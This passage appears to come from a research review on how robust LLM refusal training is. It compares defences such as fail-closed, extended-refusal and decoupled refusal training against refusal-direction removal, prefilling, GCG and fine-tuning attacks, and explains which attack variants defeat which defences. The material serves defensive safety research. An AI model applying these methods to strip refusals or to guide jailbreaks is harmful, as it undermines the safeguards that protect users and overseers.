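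The directions differed in the wording of the refusals they produced. With the direction for requests that treat the model as a person, the model stressed that it wasn't human, while the direction for incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion. Joad and colleagues then broke the activations down into simpler features and found that all the categories shared a small core of features, while many others were specific to a style or subject.

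They also deleted each direction and measured how many refusals disappeared from a pool of prompts that the models had refused.

| Direction deleted | Qwen-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| From one category (range over eleven) | 0.9–73.5% | 14.1–39.1% | 0–14.1% |
| From a mixture of all categories | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

The contrast may be exaggerated. The low figures are hard to reconcile with another of their results, in which deleting the direction for general safety refusals eliminated most refusals of harmful requests. But the bottom row matters most to an attacker, because the mixed direction is still only one vector and deleting it removed most refusals in all three models.

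A model can therefore have many refusal directions without being robust, if one vector captures enough of what they share. Varied templates may not fix this, because twenty phrasings might add twenty stylistic features and leave the shared component as easy to delete as before. The stable rank would rise, but much of the increase would be unrelated to whether the model refuses. Labunets acknowledges that stable rank doesn't measure how strongly a direction controls refusal, so the drop in refusals after deletion is better evidence than the rank.

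Experiments in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* support the same conclusion. Deleting the refusal direction in four chat models led them to give harmful answers to between 60% and 92% of 200 harmful requests. Any other refusal directions these models had were not enough to keep them refusing most of the requests.

The same weakness seems to help attackers who only write prompts. Six prompt-based attacks, ranging from gradient searches to persuasion, all reduced activity along the refusal direction, by as much as 83%. In one version of Gemma2-9B, an attack that reverses the order of the words in a request reduced this activity by 96.4%. Restoring the direction while the model answered cut the attack's success rate from about 80% to zero. Adding a random vector of the same length left the rate at 80%, so the attack worked by suppressing that particular direction.

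### Training a model to refuse without its refusal direction

Fail-closed training, the remedy proposed in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, lasts up to ten rounds. Each round finds a new refusal direction by the gradient method of Wollschläger and colleagues and trains the model to refuse with that direction and all the earlier ones deleted. The loss is

L = −log π(refusal | harmful prompt, directions deleted) + λ · KL(original model, new model)

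The first term rewards refusals that don't use the deleted directions. The second applies to harmless prompts, with no directions deleted, and penalises the model for departing from its original answers. The paper sets λ to 1. After training, the model runs with all its directions in place.

The paper compares this with four other defences, each of which trains a model to cope with a different kind of interference:

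- Recovery training uses responses that start harmfully and then refuse.
- CAT alters the vectors that represent the input's tokens.
- LAT alters the activations inside the network.
- DeepRefusal, from *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025), deletes one refusal direction at random places in the network. Its developers tried updating the direction as the model changed, but found this too unstable and calculated it once in advance.

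The table gives averages over five models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, but only four of them for direction removal. The HarmBench classifier judged the attacks. The last column shows how often the models answered XSTest's harmless requests.

| Training | Six prompt-based attacks | Direction removal | XSTest requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 28.4% | 75.4% | 92.4% |
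| Recovery training | 11.1% | 12.1% | 58.8% |
| CAT | 4.5% | 5.4% | 46.4% |
| LAT | 2.1% | 22.4% | 61.2% |
| DeepRefusal | 3.3% | 11.8% | 59.6% |
| Fail-closed | 1.6% | 2.5% | 79.6% |

Among the defences, fail-closed training did best in every column. Its small lead over LAT on prompt-based attacks could be due to chance, but LAT was much more vulnerable to direction removal. Fail-closed models also gave fewer false refusals, although that comparison may not be entirely fair because their training data included 200 of XSTest's 250 safe prompts, and the test used the other 50.

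On Granite-4.1-8B, a 2026 model, prompt-based attacks succeeded slightly less often against DeepRefusal (0.7%) than against the fail-closed model (1.9%). But DeepRefusal answered only 38% of the XSTest requests, while the fail-closed model answered all of them.

Some attacks still worked on the fail-closed models. Reversing the word order succeeded on 21.5% of requests to Gemma2-9B, and Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers to more than 80% of requests when the attacker wrote the first few words of its response. The experiments didn't include any reasoning models, which may refuse through different mechanisms.

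### Whether fail-closed training needed varied wording

The clearest evidence that the training procedure, not the source of the refusals, produced the redundancy comes from a comparison of two versions of Llama-3-8B. Both trained on refusals that the original model had written. One version followed the full method, while the other deleted only the latest direction in each round, so the model could go back to using earlier ones. After training, the experimenters deleted the directions found during training, one after another. With all ten deleted, the attack success rate was 1% for the full method and 97% for the other version.

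The 1% figure somewhat overstates the model's robustness, because the model was trained without those ten directions. Searching for a new direction in the finished model and deleting only that one gave a success rate of 17%. The last five of the ten directions were also almost inactive on harmful prompts. By then, the model may have been refusing through a mechanism that doesn't correspond to a direction, which would be harder to study and perhaps harder to delete. The paper doesn't report what happens when an attacker finds several new directions in the finished model and deletes them together.

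Unfamiliar wording may even have done some harm. In another experiment, Gemma2-2B was trained either on its own responses or on responses written in advance, including refusals by Llama-3-8B. With its own responses, the attack success rate was 47% lower and the model answered more harmless requests. The paper's explanation is that a model trained on another model's responses partly learns their style. Because the ordinary answers changed as well as the refusals, the experiment can't show how much the refusals mattered, but it suggests that developers who want varied refusals should be careful about copying them from other models.

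Fail-closed models refused in much the same way as before. In examples from Gemma2-2B, their refusals were closer to the original model's than the other defences' refusals were. But the original refusals explained why the request was harmful and suggested places to get help, rather than repeating a bare template. The experiments therefore show that a model can gain redundancy without new kinds of refusal, but not that it could do so if every refusal were the same sentence.

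They also don't rule out a benefit from varied openings. Labunets varied the openings under ordinary training, while fail-closed training kept the model's usual refusals and changed the training procedure. Training four copies of one model, with and without each change, would show whether varied openings add anything once the model has learned to refuse without its main direction. The test should let the attacker delete several newly found directions, because a defence against losing just one is easy to get around.

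## Whether giving reasons makes refusals more robust

Fail-closed training made refusal harder to remove by changing the training procedure without changing the refusals. Extended-refusal training instead keeps ordinary fine-tuning and changes what the refusals contain. Three small models trained this way kept refusing after their refusal direction was removed. The reasons in the refusals may not explain this result, because extended refusals also differ from stock phrases in several other ways.

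### Extended refusals under direction removal

Abu Shairah and colleagues took 4,289 harmful prompts from four existing collections and used GPT-4o to write a three-part answer to each. In their example, a question about faking email addresses for phishing gets a short explanation of email spoofing, then a refusal, then a warning that such attacks are illegal and cause financial loss. They added 5,711 ordinary instructions with helpful answers and fine-tuned three chat models on the combined 10,000 examples.

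They then deleted a refusal direction from each new model and from its original, choosing the direction that removed the most refusals while leaving more than 70% of responses coherent. A larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, judged the answers to CatQA, a set of 550 harmful questions. Before the deletion, the originals refused between 93% and 100% of these questions and the extended-refusal models refused all of them. The table gives the results after the deletion. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and a higher perplexity means the model predicts ordinary text less well.

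| Model after direction removal | Refusals | Coherent responses | MMLU | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, original | 20.7% | 100% | 46.8 | 18.5 |
| Llama-2-7B, extended refusals | 92.7% | 89.1% | 41.8 | 20.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, original | 15.1% | 100% | 64.0 | 22.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, extended refusals | 90.9% | 98.7% | 64.5 | 25.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, original | 13.6% | 100% | 59.6 | 24.7 |
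| Qwen2.5-1.5B, extended refusals | 96.7% | 96.2% | 54.4 | 49.5 |

The attack lowered the original models' refusal rate by about 80 percentage points and the new models' by at most 9. This difference is much larger than the one Labunets obtained by varying refusal openings.

Some of the surviving refusals may be incoherent text, because the judge sorted responses only into safe and unsafe and would count gibberish as safe. *INSEP* measures coherence and directness separately for this reason. It reports that a defended Gemma-2-2B had a harm score of 0.007 out of 1, but only 17% of its responses tried to answer the question. The problem is probably smaller here. If the coherence and refusal figures describe the same responses, coherent refusals would still make up about 82% of Llama-2's responses and 90% and 93% of the two Qwen models' responses, even if every incoherent response was counted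 as a refusal.

The overview creates a similar problem that is harder to bound. If a model writes a neutral paragraph about email spoofing and then stops, it has responded safely without refusing, and a safety judge would count the response as a success for the defence.

The attack also damaged the new models more. The perplexity of the smaller Qwen model rose from 26.7 to 49.5, and its MMLU score fell by about five points. Abu Shairah and colleagues think this suggests that extended refusals tie refusal to the model's general abilities, so that an attacker can't remove refusal without harming those abilities. But the damage may partly come from the rule for choosing a direction, which allows any direction that keeps coherence above 70%, however much it harms knowledge or perplexity. When no direction removes refusal well, the rule can select a destructive one because it reduces refusal by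 a few more points.

Before any attack, extended-refusal training lowered MMLU scores by about one point and raised perplexity slightly. According to *INSEP*, the quality tests covered only coherence, perplexity and MMLU, none of which would reveal an increase in false refusals.

### What changed besides the reasons

The main comparison sets each extended-refusal model against its original. Crediting the reasons would require a further model, trained on the same harmful prompts with short refusals. Without one, the greater length of extended refusals and their late position could explain the result, and so could two other differences:

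- The new models had additional safety training on thousands of harmful prompts. Short refusals of the same prompts might also have helped.
- Extended refusals don't share an opening. An overview of email spoofing starts with different words from an overview of explosives, and Labunets found that varied openings can weaken direction removal by themselves.

The late refusal could be especially important because the attack computes its direction from activations averaged over the last few tokens of the prompt, just before the response starts. At that point, an ordinary chat model is about to write "I can't", while an extended-refusal model is about to write an overview. If the extended-refusal model settles on refusing only at the end of that overview, the attack's direction may have little to do with refusal. An attacker who collected activations just before the refusal might find a much more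 effective direction. *INSEP* raises the related concern that extended refusals, which spread refusal across token positions, have been tested only against the standard way of estimating the direction.

The order of the three parts also makes the ethical reason an unlikely cause. A model writes one token at a time, so only the overview can affect whether it goes on to refuse, because the reason comes after the refusal. The reason could still have an effect during training, since learning to predict it changes the model's weights, but learning to predict any other text of the same length would change them too.

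Abu Shairah and colleagues also measured the distance between the models' average final-layer activations on harmful and harmless prompts, after reducing the activations to their main components. Direction removal shrank this distance by 37.8% in the original Qwen2.5-1.5B and by 13.4% in the extended-refusal version. The other two models showed the same pattern. We would expect less shrinkage if refusal had spread over many directions, but also if the attack had deleted the wrong direction.

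Comparing models trained on five sets of responses could separate these explanations: short uniform refusals, short refusals with varied openings, an overview followed by a short refusal, a short refusal followed by a reason, and a short refusal followed by unrelated text of the same length as the reason. All five sets should use the same prompts, and the attacker should be able to look for a direction anywhere in the response.

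The new models also resisted prompt-based jailbreaks better. On adversarial prompts from WildJailbreak, the attack success rate fell from 90.5% to 44.1% for the smaller Qwen model and from 93.8% to 41.0% for the larger one. Llama-2-7B was already hard to attack, and its rate on HarmBench fell from 8.1% to 1.6%. These improvements are real, but the same four differences apply. The original Qwen models complied with more than 90% of the WildJailbreak prompts, so any further safety training had a lot of room to improve them. The new Qwen models still complied with more than 40%.

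### Stronger versions of the attack

According to *INSEP*, Abu Shairah and colleagues tested extended refusals against only one kind of direction removal, did not compare them with other defences, and did not repeat the training with different random seeds. *INSEP* tested seven other defences against five attacks but did not test extended refusals. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026), which compares direction removal on newer and older models, cites Abu Shairah and colleagues' result in its overview of defences.

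The results for those seven defences give some reason to worry, because a defence can do well against the standard attack and poorly against a tuned version of it. ART, one of the seven, trains a model to keep refusing after it loses its main refusal direction. On Qwen2.5-7B, it reduced the average harm score under standard direction removal from 0.80 to 0.16. But the score with ART was 0.60 against Heretic, an open tool that searches for the best layer, strength and number of directions to delete. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* cites a similar result for defences against harmful fine-tuning on Llama-3.1-8B. An attacker who tried 96 single-layer deletions and kept the best succeeded 79–98% of the time, compared with 99% without any defence.

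*INSEP*'s own defence did better, with harm scores of 0.05 under standard direction removal and 0.17 under Heretic. It trains the model to make harmful and harmless prompts look alike along the refusal direction, and to reproduce its original refusals. Like fail-closed training, it made refusal harder to remove without adding reasons to the refusals or changing their wording. *INSEP* did not test an attacker who optimises a fresh direction on the defended model, so the worst-case harm score may be higher than 0.17.

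None of this helps much against an attacker who retrains the model. After 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning on Llama-3.2-1B, models with each of the seven defences tested had harm scores within 0.07 of the undefended model's 0.73. Extended refusals were not tested, but they would probably not do far better, since the model learns them in a short round of fine-tuning.

### Separating the refusal from the reason

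Kim and Kim ran a test that was closer to a controlled one. They fine-tuned four pretrained models without chat training on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests. Only the responses to the harmful requests differed between versions. Each version was trained on the refusal statement alone, the rationale alone, or the statement followed by the rationale. The rationale alone contains no explicit refusal. For a request about making counterfeit money, it is only an explanation that counterfeiting is illegal and carries severe penalties.

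They tested the resulting models on four sets of harmful requests: HarmBench, JailbreakBench, WildJailbreak and SORRY-Bench. Several of these sets include jailbreaks. The table gives the average share of requests that each model complied with.

| Training response | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement only | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Rationale only | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
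| Statement and rationale | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.16 |

Adding a rationale to the stock refusal lowered harmful compliance by 11 percentage points on Mistral, 4 on Llama and 2 on Gemma, and raised it by 1 on Qwen. Removing the stock refusal and keeping the rationale made almost no difference. A model can therefore learn to resist these prompts about equally well without learning a stock refusal. The rationale seems to help somewhat, though mostly on Mistral.

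Length is again a possible explanation. The statements averaged 89 characters, the rationales 361 and the two together 457. As a control, Kim and Kim kept only the first sentence of each rationale, which cut the average to 98 characters. Models trained on these short rationales still refused direct harmful requests and gave far fewer false refusals than models trained on statements of similar length. This is good evidence that length doesn't explain the difference in false refusals. But the control didn't cover the jailbreak sets, so the advantage of rationales there could still come from their length.

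Training on rationales alone may slightly weaken refusals of direct requests. On MaliciousInstruct, a set of plainly harmful instructions, Llama complied with 2% after training on both parts and 6% after training on rationales alone, while Mistral went from 0% to 6%. Most of that difference disappeared when GPT-5.1, rather than Llama-3.3-70B, judged the responses. A response that never states a refusal is presumably harder to classify, so some of these cases may be disagreements about what counts as compliance.

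### Where the false refusals come from

The clearest benefit of leaving out the refusal statement was fewer false refusals. Llama answered 71% of the XSTest prompts after training on rationales alone, compared with 39% after training on both parts. The other three models improved by 24 to 28 points.

Much of the harm comes from putting the statement first. When Kim and Kim moved it from the beginning of the training responses to the end, changing the rest as little as possible, the share of XSTest prompts answered rose from 39% to 60% on Llama, 49% to 60% on Mistral, 44% to 54% on Gemma and 37% to 61% on Qwen. Putting the statement in the middle worked about as well. Compliance with direct harmful requests stayed at 4% or less in every case. This is a point in favour of extended refusals, which also decline late, although Kim and Kim did not test the moved statements on the jailbreak sets.

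The content of the rationale mattered too. One version named the requested action ("counterfeiting money is illegal"), and another referred only to "this kind of behavior". When the rationale named the action, all four models answered more of the XSTest prompts, by 12 to 14 percentage points. Compliance with direct harmful requests also rose, by one to five points. This suggests that rationales fitted to the request teach the model to attend to what the user is asking for, but make it slightly less safe. The result doesn't test Zhang and colleagues' prediction about later training.

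In a further experiment, Kim and Kim added the refusal statement only to training responses whose request contained one particular word, such as "kill" or "money", and then asked harmless questions containing each word. Llama became more likely to refuse questions with the word that had appeared alongside the statement. The share of "shoot" questions it answered, for instance, fell from 88% to 72%, while the other versions stayed at 88–90%. The evidence for "money" is weaker. The share answered fell from 60% to 36%, but it also fell to 42% when the statement accompanied any of the other four words. With 50 questions per word, the six-point difference is three questions.

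### Varied statements and a neutral opening

Two of Kim and Kim's experiments are directly relevant to uniform wording. In one, they replaced the usual refusal statements with 15 handwritten variants in different styles, from formal to sympathetic, and kept the rationales. Some variants start with "I" and others with words such as "Regrettably" or "According". In the other, they removed the refusal statement and opened every rationale with "Thank you for asking!"

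The first figure in each cell below is the share of harmless XSTest prompts the model answered (higher is better). The second is the share of harmful AdvBench requests it complied with (lower is better).

| Response to harmful requests | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual statement, then rationale | 39% / 2% | 49% / 1% | 44% / 1% | 37% / 2% |
| Varied statement, then rationale | 55% / 2% | 63% / 10% | 44% / 6% | 43% / 4% |
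| Neutral opening, then rationale | 44% / 2% | 55% / 3% | 51% / 1% | 54% / 1% |
| Rationale only | 71% / 2% | 75% / 4% | 68% / 0% | 65% / 3% |

The main text reports these experiments only for Llama. With varied statements, the share of harmless prompts it answered rose by 16 points, and its harmful compliance stayed at 2%. Results for the other three models, reported in an appendix, are much less favorable. Mistral's share of harmless prompts answered rose by 14 points, but its compliance with plainly harmful requests rose from 1% to 10%. Gemma answered no more of the harmless prompts and complied with more of the harmful ones.

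One possible explanation is that 256 examples are too few. With 15 variants, each statement appears about 17 times, and the model may learn to refuse less firmly than it would from one phrase repeated 256 times. If so, a larger dataset might remove the disadvantage. Kim and Kim repeated their main experiments with up to 2,048 safety examples, but only for statements, rationales and the two together. For now, these results are evidence against the idea that a developer can make a model safer just by rewording its refusals.

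The neutral opening, "Thank you for asking!", also caused false refusals, though it contains no refusal. When a user asked how to fix a cracked pipe, a model trained with this opening thanked them and recommended a plumber, whereas the rationale-only model explained how to use epoxy putty. The most likely reason is that the phrase came before warnings in the training data, so the model learned to follow it with a warning. It would not have caused false refusals if it had appeared equally often before helpful answers.

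This is perhaps the best evidence that uniform wording can itself do damage, regardless of what the words mean. But the damage is to helpfulness, and refusing too readily does not in itself make a model easier to jailbreak.

Kim and Kim also measured how predictable the first word of a response was. On harmful prompts, Llama's first-token entropy was 0.04 after training on statements and rationales, and 1.11 after training on rationales alone. If they used natural logarithms, the opening was almost certain in the first case and about as uncertain as an even choice among three tokens in the second. By Labunets's argument, the rationale-only model should be harder to attack by direction removal, and its responses should be harder to cover with a list of refusal phrases.

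One result is weak evidence that the first prediction might be right. Kim and Kim tried an existing method for reducing false refusals by deleting a direction from the model. They found no direction in the rationale-only models that they could delete without changing the models' other outputs too much. This fits the hypothesis that giving reasons ties refusal to other behaviour. It could also be a quirk of lightly trained models, since the method's developers designed it for models with full chat training.

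This study does not properly test either prediction. The main text does not report how the varied statements performed on the jailbreak sets, and it includes no gradient attack. The study separates wording from reasons more cleanly than the work on extended refusals, but it uses weaker attacks. Testing its models with direction removal and with a search that penalises refusal phrases would combine the cleaner separation with stronger attacks.

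### Reasoning before the answer

An explanation that follows "I can't help with that" comes too late to affect the decision to refuse, unlike reasoning that the model does before it answers. Reasoning models first write a chain of thought, which users often don't see, and the answer depends on it. Such a model can consider a request at length and still refuse it with a stock phrase.

Prompting a model for such reasoning isn't enough to change how it refuses. Kim and Kim added "Let's think step by step" to their test prompts, and the models trained on refusal statements gave about as many false refusals as before. Developers therefore train models to produce the reasoning.

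OpenAI's main method for this, deliberative alignment, dates from 2024, and the company used it for its reasoning models o1 and o3. Yuan and colleagues describe how it works:

1. Take a safety-related prompt and add the written policy for its category, with an instruction to consult the policy before answering.
2. Have a reasoning model produce a chain of thought and an answer.
3. Use a judge model, which also has the policy, to discard examples with unsafe answers.
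4. Fine-tune the model on the original prompt, without the policy, so that it learns to produce the reasoning and the answer unaided.
5. Apply reinforcement learning to reinforce the right decisions.

Removing the policy from the prompt makes the model recall the rules for itself. The procedure does not require the final refusal to give a reason or vary in wording. Before o3 gave its stock refusal to the question about igniting a pyrotechnic compound, it classified the request in its chain of thought as help with a weapon and concluded that policy required a refusal.

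o3's answer to the disguised version of that question shows how this can fail. The published part of its reasoning treats the question as an engineering calculation and goes straight to the numbers. Training a model to reason about policy does little good if the request doesn't prompt it to think of the policy. GPT-5's reasoning about the same disguised question recognised that detailed figures could help someone use explosives. Its answer withheld them, gave a reason and suggested consulting professional standards and the manufacturer's data.

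### Refusal training against safe completion

GPT-5's response comes from safe-completion training, which builds on deliberative alignment. During fine-tuning, the model learns to choose among a direct answer, a restricted answer that stays general, and a refusal with a brief reason and alternatives. Reinforcement learning then rewards helpfulness only to the extent that the response is safe.

GPT-5 and o3 differ in many ways besides this training, so Yuan and colleagues also trained a matched pair of models, similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, with the same architecture, pretraining data and amount of safety training. One had refusal training and the other had safe-completion training. All four models answered each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users four times, and a reasoning model graded the answers.

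In the matched pair, safe-completion training improved safety on dual-use prompts, which could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and left it about the same on benign and openly malicious prompts. Safety was slightly worse on malicious requests for help with illegal activity, though Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were probably less serious.

Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, compared the models on 2,000 prompts about illegal activity:

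| | Matched model, refusals | Matched model, safe completion | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses rated safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Rated more helpful than the other model | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

In the matched pair, the safe-completion model is slightly safer than the refusal model and much more helpful. Reviewers gave the lowest safety rating to a third fewer of its responses than of the refusal model's. In automated grading, its safe responses to malicious prompts gained more than a point in helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4. We should discount that result, because the scale gives any hard refusal a 1, so a refusal that adds safety advice scores higher almost by definition.

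Failures also became less severe. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the automated grader rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe responses as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. GPT-5 also gave fewer unsafe responses, so the difference in the total number of harmful ones was even larger. A more general answer probably contains less usable detail even when it is unsafe. Attack success rates usually don't reflect this because a slightly unsafe answer and a full set of instructions count as the same failure.

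Safe-completion training changes the style of refusals, but it also trains the model to judge the safety of its response rather than the request. The improvement on dual-use prompts could come entirely from that second change. A model that checks its own output for dangerous detail has less need to guess the user's intentions, and this would be true even if its refusals were one sentence long.

The prompts also came from ordinary use of ChatGPT. Some users hide their intentions, but few will revise a request hundreds of times in response to the model's answers, as an adaptive attacker would. The reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B withstood most of the gradient attacks by Tan and colleagues, but it was also by far the largest model in their comparison. The attack also tried to make the model begin by agreeing, which a reasoning model may do long before it decides to answer. An attack on the chain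 of thought would be a harder test.

Tampering raises a similar difficulty. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem's results suggest that reasoning models compute refusals in a distinct way. If they do, the standard attack, which uses a refusal direction estimated at the end of the prompt, may miss the point where the model computes whether to refuse. That would protect the model, as a late refusal may protect an extended-refusal model, but only until an attacker looks for the direction later in the text.

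## Whether the place of a refusal matters more than its wording

If alignment is shallow, attacks that get past a model's opening words should meet little resistance, however the model would have worded its refusal. Training a model to break off partway through a harmful answer makes such attacks much less successful, even when the model always breaks off with the same word. This training can also increase false refusals, and later fine-tuning can quickly undo the protection.

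### What happens after the opening

The probability of a harmful answer h to a request x is a product:

P(h | x) = P(first token | x) · P(remaining tokens | x, first token)

Lowering only the first factor can make this product tiny. Qi and colleagues describe the extreme case, a model that never starts a harmful answer (the first factor is 0) but always completes one that someone else has started (the second is 1). In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first words of the response and lets the model continue.

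Real models come close to this. On HEx-PHI, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and a Gemma 7B chat model began 96.7% with "I am unable". When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2 produced harmful content in 42.1% of cases, rising to 57.0% when they supplied forty.

These models are both uniform and shallow, so the attack alone can't tell us which property is to blame. Another experiment by Qi and colleagues is more useful. They took pretrained models without safety training and started their responses with refusals:

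| Opening supplied | Harmful responses, Llama-2-7B | Harmful responses, Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Quite different phrases all worked, and the least ambiguous one worked best. Safety training can therefore take the same shortcut whether refusals open in many ways or in only one.

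### Wording and depth as separate changes

A developer can vary the wording of refusals without changing where they occur, or the other way round. The table shows how well each kind of model should resist attacks if uniform wording weakens the model, is a symptom of shallow training, or is an advantage.

| | Refuses only at the start | Can refuse at any point |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform wording | Cause: weak. Symptom: weak. Advantage: strong. | Cause: weak. Symptom: strong. Advantage: strong. |
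| Varied wording | Cause: stronger. Symptom: weak. Advantage: weaker. | Cause: strongest. Symptom: strong. Advantage: weaker. |

If wording is the cause, the bottom row should have better results than the top. If shallow training is the cause, the right column should have better results than the left, and the rows should hardly differ. The predictions for the third view are based on Li, Liu and colleagues, since other supporters of uniform refusals make no prediction about attacks.

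Most chat models from 2023 and 2024 belong in the top left. Labunets's copies of OLMo with varied openings belong in the bottom left. They resisted direction removal somewhat better than copies with a single opening. Decoupled refusal training, described below, belongs in the top right.

The bottom-right cell is nearly empty. Extended refusals don't belong there, even though they decline late, because the text before the refusal is harmless, so the model doesn't learn to abandon a harmful answer. The same is true of the refusal statements that Kim and Kim moved to the end of a response. None of these experiments trained the same model in all four ways.

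### Why training concentrates on the opening

When a model learns to produce a target token, the loss pushes that token's score up with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. If a pretrained model gives "I" a 5% chance of opening its response to a harmful request, the push is 0.95. After "I cannot fulfill your", the word "request" may already have a probability of 99%, so the push is only 0.01.

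Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) prove this as a theorem in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. They assume that after some position the pretrained model gives every token of the training response a probability above 1 − ε. The gradient of the model's predictions at those positions is then smaller than C√(2ε), where C limits how strongly the weights affect the model's token scores. Both supervised fine-tuning and DPO would therefore mostly train the opening of the response.

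The assumption is stronger than the data support. In their measurements on two Llama models, the average probability rose sharply after the first few tokens but only to around 0.5, so training on the later tokens still gives the model a sizeable push. Much of that push probably affects which of several suitable words comes next rather than whether the model refuses, so a weaker form of the argument may still hold.

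In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues offer a different explanation, that the training signal weakens at later tokens because they depend on a longer context. They looked for tokens that were still more likely under the pretrained model than under the chat model and found mostly line breaks, brackets and other formatting. Penalising such tokens while Llama-3.1-8B generated its response cut the success rate of a prefilling attack from 47.5% to 0.2%. The model's weights and training refusals stayed the same, so the later part of a response can become safer without changing how developers write refusals.

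Wording may still make safety training shallow in another way. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) argues that standardised refusal openings are so easy to predict that a model learns to do so from superficial cues, such as the word "exploit" in a request. Once it predicts them well, little gradient remains for learning which requests are harmful. Choosing among twenty openings at random wouldn't restore that signal, because the remaining loss would come from guessing which opening was chosen. Refusals fitted to each request might restore some of it.

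### Practice at recovering from a harmful start

Qi and colleagues' remedy is to fine-tune the model on responses that begin harmfully and then refuse. They used 256 harmful requests, training the model half the time on an ordinary refusal and otherwise on a refusal that followed up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. They also trained on ordinary instructions to keep the model helpful.

Prefilling attacks that supplied 5 to 40 tokens succeeded against the resulting Llama-2-7B-Chat in 2.8–4.5% of cases, down from 42.1–57.0% before the training. GCG's success rate on AdvBench fell from 65.6% to 19.0%. The training hardly affected answers to ordinary instructions, which a judge preferred to an older model's answers 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%.

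Later tests on the same model confirm the gain in robustness. Bach and colleagues found that recovery training reduced prefilling success from 23.0% to 0.8% and GCG success from 51.0% to 1.6%. The size of the GCG drop is uncertain because the original model's result had a standard deviation of 42.9 points. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, recovery training lowered the average success of six prompt-based attacks on Llama-2 from 14.2% to 2.2%. Most of this drop came from GCG, whose success rate fell from 58.0% to 3.5%, while that of an attack that repeatedly rewords the request fell only from 11.0% to 9.0%.

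In the same experiment, the share of harmless XSTest requests that Llama-2 answered dropped from 72% to 30%. A comparison on ordinary instructions would not show this drop, because few of them contain alarming words.

### One stock word at every position

Decoupled refusal training, the method in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, extends this practice to every token of a harmful answer. Its loss for a request x, a safe response s and a harmful answer h is

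L = −log P(s | x, h₁ … hₖ) − Σ log P("sorry" | x, h₁ … hₜ₋₁)

The first term trains the model to give a safe response after a harmful opening of random length k. The second trains it to output the same target, "sorry", at every position t in the harmful answer, so a harmful answer of 200 tokens provides 200 training examples of stopping. The loss does not reward the harmful tokens themselves.

The paper's experiments used 3,000 harmful requests alongside 60,000 helpful examples, and people judged the results. For Llama-3-70B, trained from the pretrained version, the attack success rates were:

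| Safety training | Code-completion attack | Average of four prompt-only attacks | Average of two attacks with more access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 86.0% | 63.6% | 84.5% |
| Safe response after a harmful opening | 88.0% | 55.8% | 30.5% |
| "Sorry" at every position | 28.0% | 17.6% | 8.5% |
| Both | 21.5% | 11.8% | 3.0% |

The first of the four prompt-only attacks hides the request in a coding task, so the harm becomes apparent only as the answer develops. Training with one harmful opening per example didn't help against this attack. Training on "sorry" at every position cut the attack's success by two thirds, even though that refusal target is as uniform as possible.

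This is good evidence that training a model to refuse later in a response can help even when the wording of the refusal doesn't vary. Varied wording might still do better, and some of the gain may come from the much larger number of training signals. Exposure to harmful answers is not enough on its own, since DPO with the same safe and harmful responses did not improve resistance to the coding attack.

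The training also changed where in a response models refuse. Under attack, 478 of the 480 refusals by the ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct contained a refusal word within the first five tokens. After training on "sorry" at every position, 22.3% of Llama-3-70B's responses contained a refusal word beyond the thirtieth token. A late refusal could come after the model has revealed something dangerous, so the researchers also applied a stricter score that counted any harmful step as a failure. The results barely changed in almost all cases, which means the model usually stopped before giving a harmful step.

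False refusals on XSTest rose from 18.8% to 64.0%. Adding 200 XSTest examples to the training data brought them down to 18.0%, while the average attack success rate rose from 8.8% to 13.2%. The test used the remaining XSTest prompts, so the fix may work less well on other kinds of harmless requests.

Relying on a single word could create a new weakness if the model can apologise and then comply. The researchers tested this by supplying an opening that apologised and then promised to answer anyway, and the model stayed safe on every request they tried. A gradient search that penalises "sorry" would be a harder test, as would direction removal. If Labunets is right, identical targets at every position should concentrate refusal and make it easier to remove. But in the fail-closed experiments, recovery training with ordinary refusals made direction removal much less successful, so depth seems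 to offer some protection against tampering too. *Beyond Surface Alignment* treats shallow refusals and a fragile internal mechanism as separate faults, and its method trains against both.

### Making harmful text less likely

A model can learn to refuse after a harmful opening and still find the rest of the harmful answer fairly likely. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, therefore add a penalty on the harmful answer itself. If r is the answer's probability under the model in training divided by its probability under the original model, their loss, called DOOR, simplifies to

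L = −log π(refusal | x, h₁ … hₖ) + (2/β) · log(1 + r^β)

The second term pushes the model to make harmful text less likely, just as some gradient attackers make refusals less likely. As with the unlikelihood loss, this push weakens as the harmful text becomes less likely. At the β of 0.5 used in the experiments, making the harmful answer 100 times less likely reduces the push from 1 to about 0.18.

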